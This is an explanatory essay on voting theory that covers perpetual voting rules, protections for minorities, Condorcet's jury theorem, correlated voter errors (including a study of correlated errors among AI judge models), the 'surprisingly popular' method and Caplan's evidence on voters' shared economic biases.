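Instead of blocking the majority, a voting rule can let the minority win some of the time. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, starts from five friends who dine together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Majority rule sends them to a French restaurant every time, although going for Indian food 40% of the time seems fairer. Lackner's perpetual voting rules keep a record of who got their way before and use it to weight later votes. One of them, Perpetual PAV, works as follows:

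1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1 and votes for whichever options they approve of.
2. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins.
3. Each voter's weight becomes 1 divided by one more than the number of votes they have won so far.

Here is the result for ten votes in the town of 60 and 40, if ties go to the larger bloc.

| Vote | Weight of the 60 | Weight of the 40 | Winner |
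|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Larger bloc |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | Smaller bloc |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | Larger bloc |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Larger bloc (tie) |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | Smaller bloc |
| 6 | 15 | 13.3 | Larger bloc |
| 7 | 12 | 13.3 | Smaller bloc |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | Larger bloc |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | Larger bloc (tie) |
| 10 | 8.6 | 10 | Smaller bloc |

The smaller bloc wins four votes out of ten, where majority rule would have given it none. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) shows that with fixed blocs this procedure matches the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

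Lackner and Maly prove that a rule can't be proportional in general if it only raises the weights of losers and never lowers those of winners. Suppose a town has blocs of 60, 30 and 10 voters, and each defeat adds 1 to a voter's weight. The bloc of 10 gains 10 in total weight per defeat, but the larger blocs gain weight fast enough to stay ahead, so it never wins. Perpetual PAV, which lowers winners' weights, would give the three blocs six, three and one of the first ten votes.

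Researchers have since developed guarantees for groups that agree only some of the time. In one version, if a group makes up a share s of the voters and agrees in t votes, at least s × t of the results, rounded down, must each satisfy someone in the group. The 40 agree in all ten votes, so they are entitled to four such results. If they agreed in only five, they would be entitled to two. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) develops a stronger guarantee that also covers groups whose members agree only partially, and shows that computers can find suitable results efficiently.

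### What proportionality over time costs

Proportional rules satisfy fewer people in total. In the town of 60 and 40, the average chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.52, just as it does when the blocs take turns. The loss can be much larger when there are many small groups. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) compares the highest possible total satisfaction with the highest a proportional result allows. The loss almost disappears if each sufficiently large and united group only has to win at least once and there are far more rounds of voting than voters. Under stronger guarantees, the worst-case ratio can grow with the square root of the number of voters, even when there are about as many rounds as voters.

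The rules are also open to manipulation. Under Perpetual PAV, a majority can fill the agenda with questions on which everyone agrees. After nine such votes, everyone in the town has a weight of one-tenth, and the larger bloc leads by 6 to 4. It can then win the next six disputed votes, the last on a tie. Perpetual Consensus, another of Lackner's rules, avoids this problem, but its weights are harder to explain.

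Voters can also free-ride: someone who is sure their favourite will win can vote for something else, enjoy the result and keep a higher weight for later votes. In *Online Temporal Voting*, Borodin and Lueger (2026) report that no known rule offers meaningful proportionality while removing every incentive to vote dishonestly. They also find that some proportional rules remove any incentive to vote dishonestly to improve the current result, which may be enough when people know little about future votes.

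Individuals get weaker protection than groups. Suppose eight people vote on three yes-or-no questions and each has a different set of answers. Whatever the results, one person will disagree with all three, even though half the voters took that person's side on each question. Some rules limit how many times in a row someone can lose, but the limit may be too high to help much. Under Lackner's Perpetual Reset, nobody in a group of five can lose more than seven times in a row, but somebody in a group of 100 might lose 197 times in a row.

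These rules count wins regardless of what is at stake, which is their biggest drawback for a minority at risk of oppression. The 40 might win votes on four bus shelters and lose the one on whether they can stay in the town. Lackner doubts that perpetual voting always suits high-stakes politics, especially where some voters hold extreme and harmful views, because the same rule would guarantee those voters their share of victories. Perpetual voting seems better suited to clubs, university departments and routine local spending.

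### Persistent minorities and single intense interests

A group that loses every vote needs different help from a group that cares deeply about one. For example, the bloc of 40 in a town of 100 disagrees with its neighbours about everything. In another town of 100, ten worshippers disagree with their neighbours only about the chapel, which the other 90 want to close.

| Device | The bloc of 40 | The ten worshippers |
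|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds threshold for any change | Can block every change but can't pass one | Lose the chapel, 90 to 10 |
| Court-enforced freedom of worship | No help with roads, taxes or schools | Keep the chapel if the town obeys the court |
| Group veto | Can block changes if the constitution names the group | Can save the chapel if the constitution names the group |
| Local self-government | Win local votes if they live together | Keep the chapel only if they can outvote the others in their district |
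| Perpetual PAV | Win four votes in ten | Lose the chapel |

Perpetual PAV doesn't protect the worshippers because they have won all the other votes, so their weights have fallen along with everyone else's. Quadratic voting would save the chapel if each worshipper cared more than nine times as much as each opponent. It wouldn't reliably help the 40, because their opponents may care just as much as they do. A specific right best protects a group with one vital interest that a constitution can describe in advance. Proportional rules and local self-government do more for a group whose problem is how often it loses.

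### Limits that protect and limits that entrench

Powerful minorities also benefit from counter-majoritarian rules, and have often written them. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) propose a way to tell which limits belong in a democracy. They argue that majorities should not be able to take away individual liberties or rig the democratic process, but that whoever wins the most votes should govern and legislative majorities should be able to pass ordinary laws.

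Juan Perón's Argentina shows why the democratic process needs protection from majorities. His party won 109 of 158 seats in Congress in 1946, then used that majority to remove three of the five Supreme Court justices and make it a crime to "disrespect" the government. But limits on a majority can also stop it from governing. In Thailand in 2023, an opposition coalition held 312 of the 500 seats in the elected house, but 250 senators appointed by the military also voted on the prime minister, and the coalition's candidate lost. Levitsky and Ziblatt also object to the Senate filibuster and to courts that strike down ordinary legislation on debatable grounds, as the US Supreme Court did with laws on child labour and working hours in the early twentieth century.

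The political scientist Barry Weingast defends wider limits, arguing that powerful minorities may otherwise overthrow democracy. For example, Chilean landowners who feared losing their property under an elected socialist government supported the 1973 military coup. Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden have few such limits and are among the world's most stable democracies. But these five rich countries are weak evidence about poorer or more divided ones. Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves suggest that welfare states, low inequality and mobile capital make losing an election less frightening to elites.

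Their distinction works well for a military-appointed senate or a ban on opposition newspapers, but less well for a neighbourhood that loses every vote on clinics, parks and roads for thirty years. None of those votes violates a basic liberty or rigs an election, so Levitsky and Ziblatt would leave them all to the majority. They favour proportional representation in parliament, which could give such a neighbourhood a voice, but a permanent majority could still outvote its representatives.

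In *Democracy without liberalism is not democracy*, Pettit argues that citizens share control over government only if they can both vote and contest what the government does, through independent courts and free media. He rejects the common populist complaint that any court which overrules an elected government is undemocratic, which he says mistakes elections for the whole of democracy. The Greek word for democracy meant that ordinary people had control over government, and ancient Athens filled most offices by lottery. In Pettit's view, a minority that sues the government is taking part in democracy, just as it does when it votes.

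This is a good answer to the claim that courts have no place in a democracy, but it doesn't settle Waldron's question of who should have the last word when citizens and judges still disagree. Contestation has one advantage over a bare veto, which can block a decision without explanation. In court or in the press, the chapel-goers can present the medical evidence that they don't spread disease, which may change the minds of some people who voted against them.

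## When voters' errors cancel out and when they add up

When a town votes on a question of fact, such as whether a chapel spreads disease, adding voters can make the right answer more likely to win, but it can do the same for a shared mistake.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet described a case in 1785 where voters' errors tend to cancel out. A group votes by majority rule between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of judging correctly, called competence, and it is above one half. Their errors are also independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

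| Independent voters | Majority is right if competence is 0.6 | If competence is 0.51 | If competence is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 74% | under 0.01% |

The majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows because of the law of large numbers. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the share of correct votes gets closer to 60%, which is enough to win. With 101 voters, the expected number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The correct side loses only if it gets 50 votes or fewer, which is more than two standard deviations below the expected number and happens about 2% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it would have to fall more than six standard deviations below the expected number to lose, because its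 expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

When each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right, each additional pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right. The pair can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both new voters join the other side. They correct a wrong majority 1.5 times as often as they overturn a right one.

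Under Condorcet's assumptions, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right even if each voter is only slightly more reliable than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters each have a 0.51 probability of being right, the majority will be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Real electorates are plainly fallible on yes-or-no questions, so at least one of Condorcet's assumptions must usually be false.

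If competence is below one half, the same arithmetic makes the majority more likely to be wrong than a single voter. With 101 voters of competence 0.4, the majority is wrong 98% of the time. Voters do worse than a coin flip only if a systematic error pulls most of them towards the wrong answer, as the economist Bryan Caplan argues happens with economic policy.

When voters differ in competence, a majority can also be less reliable than its best member. Suppose an expert with a competence of 0.9 shares a decision with two people whose competence is 0.6. The majority of the three is right 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. It takes about 40 independent voters with a competence of 0.6 to match the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a large group still approaches certainty if its members' average competence stays far enough above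 one half, though each new member may not make it more reliable. The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts, which these differences might seem to favour, arguing that nobody can identify the more competent citizens beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly refuse to be ruled by them.

Condorcet also assumed that people vote for what they believe, but even jurors who all want the right verdict may have a reason not to. Suppose one of nine jurors thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which may be reason enough for her to vote for acquittal. If all nine thought the defendant guilty and reasoned this way, they would acquit. But the reasoning assumes that the other eight vote honestly, so it fails if everyone adopts it. In a large electorate,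 a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive that even a slight wish to be honest should outweigh such calculations.

### Why separate votes are still correlated

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that consults a group of economists in late 2007, as the US housing market starts to fall. It asks each one whether a recession is coming and prevents any contact between them. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. They may also share a mistaken theory about how to read the figures, or the weather may give them all a headache.

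The economists in this example don't influence each other, but their errors are correlated because they have common causes. If one economist is wrong, it is more likely that the figures are misleading, and so that the others are wrong too. The flood map in the levee town had the same effect, since 900 people who never spoke to each other could all have trusted it.

Suppose the evidence is good on 70% of the questions that an electorate faces, and each voter's competence on those is 0.75. On the other 30% the evidence is misleading, and competence is 0.25. Average competence is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, which is 0.6, the same as in the first column of the earlier table. The results are very different:

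| Voters | Majority is right if errors are independent | If voters share the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |
| 1,000,001 | almost 100% | 70% |

A huge electorate is almost always right when the evidence is good, which is 70% of the time, and almost always wrong when the evidence misleads, so it is right 70% of the time. The correlation between voters is not very strong. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right, which rises to 69% if another voter is right and falls to 47% if another voter is wrong. This correlation hardly matters in a small group, but in a large one, whether the majority is right depends almost entirely on the shared evidence.

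The size of the majority doesn't show whether the voters' evidence was good or misleading. About 75% of them agree in either case, on the correct answer when the evidence is good and on the wrong one when it is misleading.

### Independence against competence

One way to rescue Condorcet's theorem is to hold the common causes fixed. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that events that don't influence each other become independent once we take their common causes into account. Elections in which voters see the same flood map, read the same newspapers and have the same weather differ only in private factors, such as a quarrel at home or a careless reading of the map.

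This idea leads to the conditional jury theorem. Both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if voters' errors are independent given the facts and each voter's competence is above one half whatever the facts are. "The facts" are whatever we choose to hold fixed. In a trial, they might include only whether the defendant is guilty, or also what the witnesses said.

Dietrich and Spiekermann show that making one of the theorem's two conditions easier to justify makes the other harder. Voters' errors are independent only if we hold fixed nearly everything the voters share, including the evidence. But some evidence is misleading, and most voters who rely on it will be wrong, so competence isn't always above one half. If we hold less fixed, good and bad evidence are averaged together, which makes it easier to believe that voters are usually right, but their errors are no longer independent. In the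 70–30 example, voters are competent on average and independent given the evidence, but no single choice of what to hold fixed makes both conditions true.

They solve this by weakening the condition on competence. Their version, now known as the competence-sensitive jury theorem, allows competence to fall below one half on some questions, but it must be at least as likely to lie any given distance above one half as the same distance below. The 70–30 example meets this condition because a competence of 0.75 is more common than one of 0.25. Larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but as groups grow, their reliability approaches a ceiling. This ceiling equals the share of questions on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half.

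The condition is stricter than it may look. In another of their examples, half of all questions are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.49. An individual is right 74% of the time, more often than a group of 101 (about 71%) or a group of 10,001 (only about 51%). This is because on the misleading questions each voter is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

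On this account, better evidence can make a large electorate more accurate when adding voters barely helps. If schools or newspapers turned a third of the misleading questions in the 70–30 example into easy ones, a huge electorate would be right 80% of the time instead of 70%, while doubling the number of voters would change almost nothing. Discussion before a vote might also help, because people learn about evidence that only others had seen. It also makes their errors more correlated, which looks like a drawback in Condorcet's original version but does no harm if people's competence improves enough. The danger is that people may share misleading evidence as readily as good evidence.

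### Errors in numerical estimates

Groups sometimes estimate a number, such as how high a river will rise. Averaging many people's estimates removes some of their error, and a short derivation shows how much.

1. Write each person's estimate as the truth, plus a shared bias b, plus an individual error that is zero on average. The individual errors have variance s², and any two of them have correlation ρ.
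2. The average of n estimates is then wrong by b plus the average of the n individual errors. Its mean squared error is b² plus the variance of that average.
3. The variance of the sum of the individual errors includes n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which is s²/n + (n − 1)ρs²/n.
4. Rearranging this gives the result:

Mean squared error = b² + ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/n

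Only the last term shrinks as n grows. Suppose people underestimate floods by 30 cm on average, their individual errors have a standard deviation of 50 cm, and the correlation is 0.2. The first column gives the number of people, the next four are in square centimetres, and the last is the square root of the total, in centimetres.

| People | b² | ρs² | (1 − ρ)s²/n | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
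| 1 | 900 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,400 | 58 cm |
| 10 | 900 | 500 | 200 | 1,600 | 40 cm |
| 100 | 900 | 500 | 20 | 1,420 | 38 cm |
| 1,000,000 | 900 | 500 | 0.002 | 1,400 | 37 cm |

If the people's errors had no shared bias or correlation, 100 people together would typically be off by only 5 cm. With both, even a million people together would typically be off by at least 37 cm, and most of the possible improvement comes from the first ten people.

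Averaging people's estimates removes neither bias nor correlated error, but the two are different problems. Bias is an error in the same direction in every flood, so an engineer who has kept records can correct it, for example by adding 30 cm to the town's estimate. Correlated error might make the estimate too high this year because of a frightening news report and too low next year because of a dry spring, so no fixed adjustment can correct it. It becomes smaller if people rely on more varied sources. It would also average out over many floods, but that doesn't help a town that is deciding about one.

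### Opinion leaders

Votes can also be correlated because voters follow the same adviser. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced a simple model of this in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (1989). Each voter has a fixed probability of adopting an opinion leader's view about which option is correct, and otherwise relies on their own judgement.

Suppose the leader is right 90% of the time, and voters have a competence of 0.6 when they think for themselves. If each voter follows the leader one time in five, their chance of voting correctly is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 when the leader is right and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 when the leader is wrong. On average it rises to 0.66, so every individual voter gains from having the leader. The effect on the group depends on its size:

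| Voters | Majority is right without a leader | With the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 66% |
| 11 | 75% | 85% |
| 101 | 98% | 93% |
| 1,000,001 | almost 100% | 90% |

A small committee benefits because the leader knows more than its members do. A large electorate is almost certain to be right on its own, but if voters follow the leader more than one time in six, it becomes only as reliable as the leader. Below that point, each voter is still more likely than not to vote correctly when the leader is wrong, so a large enough electorate can overrule the leader's mistakes.

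The 2023 paper *Are good leaders truly good?* finds a related paradox, in which the jury theorem can fail because the leader is reliable. Its abstract concludes that "good leaders may be bad, while bad leaders may be good." This makes sense if a leader's good record gives people more reason to follow the leader and rely less on their own knowledge.

However, Estlund (1994) argued in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that following advisers can make a majority more reliable under certain conditions. The number of advisers matters. If each of the 101 voters followed a different adviser, and the advisers were independent of each other and each right 90% of the time, each voter would still have a competence of 0.66, but the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

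### When correlation does no harm

The error formula assumes that every pair of voters is equally correlated, but neighbours usually have more in common than strangers. If the correlations vary, the term ρs² becomes the average covariance between different voters' errors, which measures how strongly two voters' errors tend, on average, to be in the same direction.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large population will almost certainly find the right answer if three conditions hold. Each person's expected vote must point to the correct answer, which removes the bias from the error formula. The average covariance between votes must shrink towards zero as the population grows, which removes the correlated part. The average variance must grow more slowly than the population, which removes the individual part. The theorem covers majority rule, averaging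 and many other aggregation rules.

The result allows strong correlation between friends. Suppose each person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of ten friends and none with anyone else's. In a town of 1,001, the average correlation is 0.5 × 10/1,000, or 0.005, and in a country of a million it is about 0.000005. Pivato shows that the number of friends can even increase with the population, as long as it grows more slowly than the population does. Some people can have enormous numbers of contacts, as in many real social networks, if the average stays low enough. The result also holds when people discuss the question, provided that nobody has too much influence on the discussion.

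But if a newspaper that everyone reads gives every pair of voters a correlation of 0.2, the average correlation is 0.2 whether they live in a village or a country of a hundred million. Nationwide media, a standard school curriculum and a single official forecast can all have this effect, so Pivato's theorem seems to offer less reassurance about broadcasting than about gossip.

Voters' errors can also be negatively correlated, which helps because one voter's error then tends to offset another's. Pivato suggests that a free press and adversarial trials may encourage this by exposing people to opposing arguments. Rival parties may encourage it too, but the members of each party could become so alike that the gain disappears.

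Pivato's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the opinion-leader example, if voters follow the leader only one time in ten, their errors remain slightly correlated however many voters there are. A very large electorate is still almost always right, because each voter has a 54% chance of being right even when the leader is wrong.

### Nine AI judges with two effective votes

Correlation is hard to measure in real elections, partly because there is often no agreed answer to check the votes against. It is easier to measure in panels of AI models, which developers use to grade the output of other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or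 did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish converts this into a number of effective votes, which is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the panel's. It follows from the variance part of the error formula. Setting ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/n equal to s²/m and solving for m gives

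m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the nine models, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At the same average correlation, adding more models could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual strengths and weaknesses would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with 0.02% expected under independence.

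The result held up in several variations. On two other sets of sentences, the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and the best single model beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, because pairs from the same company were only a little more correlated than other pairs. Giving more weight to the more accurate models closed less than 1% of the gap in the main test.

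Kohli estimates that panels of people would have had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same tasks. This comparison favours the people, because a human majority also defined the correct answers. On pairs where the human labels were divided, the models may have shared a reasonable reading rather than a mistake. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of models had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli calls the results a snapshot of the models tested, and newer models may differ. Human raters who share a bias can cause the same problem when developers train AI on their judgements.

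The number of effective votes doesn't determine how often a majority is right, though it is a useful warning. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example with competences of 0.99 and 0.49, a huge electorate has about three effective votes. A majority of three independent voters with the same average competence would be right 83% of the time, but the electorate is right only 50% of the time. Kaniovski (2008) proves two theorems that support this point in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. In one, positive correlation makes a competent jury less reliable, and adding jurors can make it less reliable until the jury reaches a certain size. In the other, which makes different assumptions about how the votes combine, the same correlation has no effect on the jury's reliability.

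Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when judges have much in common. Judges with little in common may disagree even when the majority is very likely to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A close vote should still lower confidence. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall but in only 84.5% of those where the vote is eight to six.

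### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Since misleading evidence can produce the same landslide as good evidence, telling them apart requires more information than the votes contain. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking people what they think others will say. Their method has three steps:

1. Each person answers the question.
2. Each person also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer.
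3. The winner is the answer whose actual share of the votes exceeds its average predicted share, even if it has fewer votes.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who knew this tended to expect that most others would get it wrong. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them. Together, the two groups predicted more yes votes than there were, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

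A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose 60% of people would say yes in a world where Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 90% would say yes in a world where it is. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, and at first they consider the two equally likely. Each person then treats their own impression as evidence. Those inclined to say yes now put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60%, so they predict 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% yes votes. Those inclined to say no put the chance at 20% and predict 66%.

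| | Philadelphia isn't the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% |
| Majority's answer | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Everyone predicts a vote between 60% and 90%, because nobody is certain which world is real. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so whether it is above or below the average prediction shows which world is real.

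Asking people how confident they are is not an adequate substitute. In the Philadelphia question, people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions that produce exactly the same votes and confidence levels but have opposite correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

They tested their method on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split fairly evenly, so their predictions could rarely overturn the majority.

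The art test shows how shared knowledge can mislead a majority. Most artworks are cheap, so people who don't recognise one guess a low price. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They had all applied the same reasonable assumption, so the vote counted it once for each person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

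The "surprisingly popular" method has done less well at predicting the future. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared it with majority voting and the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Predictions and participants | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
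|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Same games, best scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all online participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same races, best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable participants | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method did slightly better than the majority when the participants knew the subject, but only by a few games or races. It did worse among people who merely rated themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics. These results are too close to show a dependable advantage. They suggest that the method needs some people who know the answer or have good evidence about it, and there may be few such people when the question is about a future event.

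Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that even in theory the method can produce only the answer that the available evidence supports. If everyone in the levee town trusts the wrong flood map, nobody has reason to expect an error, so the voters' predictions can't reveal it. If 100 of the town's 1,000 voters know about the error and expect the others to miss it, the method may reveal what they know.

However, the "surprisingly popular" method can select a well-known false belief. Suppose 5% of people think the moon landings were faked, and on average people predict that only 2% do. The method would then conclude that the landings were faked, because more people believe it than predicted. You can't tell from the two percentages whether a minority knows something others don't or is just larger than people realise. The proof that the method works rules out this problem by assuming that people understand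 how opinion would differ if the other answer were true, which is a lot to expect on a complicated public question.

The method is also easy to manipulate when people care about the result. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that it assumes people don't answer strategically. In the levee town, someone who wanted the levee could make it surprisingly popular by predicting that almost nobody would vote for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions and honest answers, but a reward large enough for a quiz may be too small to outweigh the benefit of keeping a house dry.

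## Evidence that voters share the same mistakes

Many voters know little about politics, but their errors might do no harm if they are random. In the early 1990s, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that one person's answers to an opinion survey may be partly random, but the random parts "tend to cancel each other out" across a large population. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002), quotes this argument and tries to show that it fails for economic policy.

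A small lean towards the wrong answer among uninformed voters can cancel out the votes of those who know the right one. Suppose 1,100 people vote on a question that has a right answer. A hundred of them know it and the other 1,000 guess. If the guesses split evenly, the right answer wins by 600 to 500. But if the guessers favour the wrong answer by 550 to 450, the vote is tied at 550 each.

### Economists and the public

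To detect a shared error, researchers need to know both what most people believe and what is true, which they can sometimes look up. Caplan's 2006 essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* reports a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of the federal budget, and only 14% named Social Security, the public pension programme. Foreign aid is about 1% of the budget, and Social Security is one of its largest items.

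Most beliefs about policy are harder to check. For these, Caplan compared the public's answers with economists' answers in a 1996 survey, in which 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same 37 questions. One question was whether "too many immigrants" was a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why the economy was not doing better. Of the public, 47% called it a major reason, while 80% of the economists called it no reason.

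The table gives average answers to this and similar questions, scored from 0 (no reason) to 2 (major reason).

| Possible reason for economic trouble | Public | Economists | Gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Too much foreign aid | 1.53 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Business profits too high | 1.27 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Companies sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
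| Taxes too high | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Inadequate education and job training | 1.56 | 1.61 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, so they might simply favour policies that suit them. To allow for this, Caplan adjusted for income, income growth, job security, education, age, race, sex, party and ideology. The last column estimates the gap that would remain between a typical member of the public and an economist who matched them on all of these. About 70% of the gap on immigration remains, but less than half of the gap on taxes does.

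Ideology did not explain the disagreement either. The typical economist was a moderate Democrat, and the gap grew slightly when Caplan (2002) accounted for politics in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*.

Caplan sorts the public's errors into four biases. In his account, people underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, equate prosperity with employment instead of production, and think the economy is doing worse than it is.

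Income had almost no effect on what non-economists believed. Among otherwise similar people, 44% of the poorest and 42% of the richest thought that business tax breaks were a major problem. Caplan takes this as evidence that people think about economic policy as citizens and want what is best for society. People who want the same thing and share the same mistake will all support the same bad policy, and Caplan argues that well-meaning voters with biased beliefs are more likely to produce serious policy failures than selfish voters with accurate beliefs.

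### Ignorance or irrationality

Economists had long explained voters' ignorance by noting that one vote is unlikely to decide an election, so voters have little reason to study policy. Caplan thinks this explains too little. He argues that people who merely lacked information would be unsure, but many voters are confident and some get angry when contradicted. He proposes that false political beliefs are comforting and rarely harm the person who holds them, so people relax their usual standards of evidence.

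Suppose a trade restriction would cost every household $1,000 a year, and a single vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it passes. Someone who votes for it because blaming foreigners feels good bears an expected cost of a hundredth of a cent. If 100 million households vote the same way and the restriction passes, they lose $100 billion a year. A person who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking, by contrast, suffers much of the harm personally.

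In a reply to Caplan's essay, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argued that ignorance is enough to explain voters' errors. He recalled a conference at which economists wondered why Scandinavians still supported foreign aid after the economist Peter Bauer had argued that it does harm. The economists suggested various unsavoury motives. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer into Swedish, Norwegian or Finnish, since Scandinavians might not know his argument.

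Friedman and Stephen Bennett later added that nobody can refuse to weigh an argument they have never heard. Caplan (2008), in *Reply to My Critics*, answered that there is a lot of middle ground between a deliberate choice and an accident. A drunk driver chooses to drink without choosing to crash, and a voter may likewise choose not to listen.

Anger is weak evidence of irrationality, because people also get angry when someone contradicts them about things they know well. Ignorance alone can also produce a shared error. If the obvious guess about how trade works is wrong, people who have never studied trade will still tend to make it. Whether the cause is ignorance or irrationality matters more for the remedy, because a good explanation should help people who have never heard one but may do little for people who enjoy believing the opposite.

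### Whether economists are a fair standard

When economists and the public disagree, at least one group is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Friedman pointed out that a degree shows only that someone has learned what their teachers believe, and that Caplan would hardly trust a survey of economists trained in the Soviet Union.

Economists may also be less objective than they think. For *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated statements about economics. The researchers varied the name attached to each statement. Economists agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to someone outside the mainstream.

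Some of the expert consensus has changed since 1996. The economists in Caplan's data mostly saw little harm in companies sending jobs overseas. From 2013 onwards, David Autor and colleagues found that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated jobs in many American manufacturing areas, and that those jobs were slow to come back. The public's worry about jobs now looks less foolish, though these findings don't show that trade made the country poorer. The economists of 1996 had learned similar theories and read similar studies, so their errors were probably correlated too.

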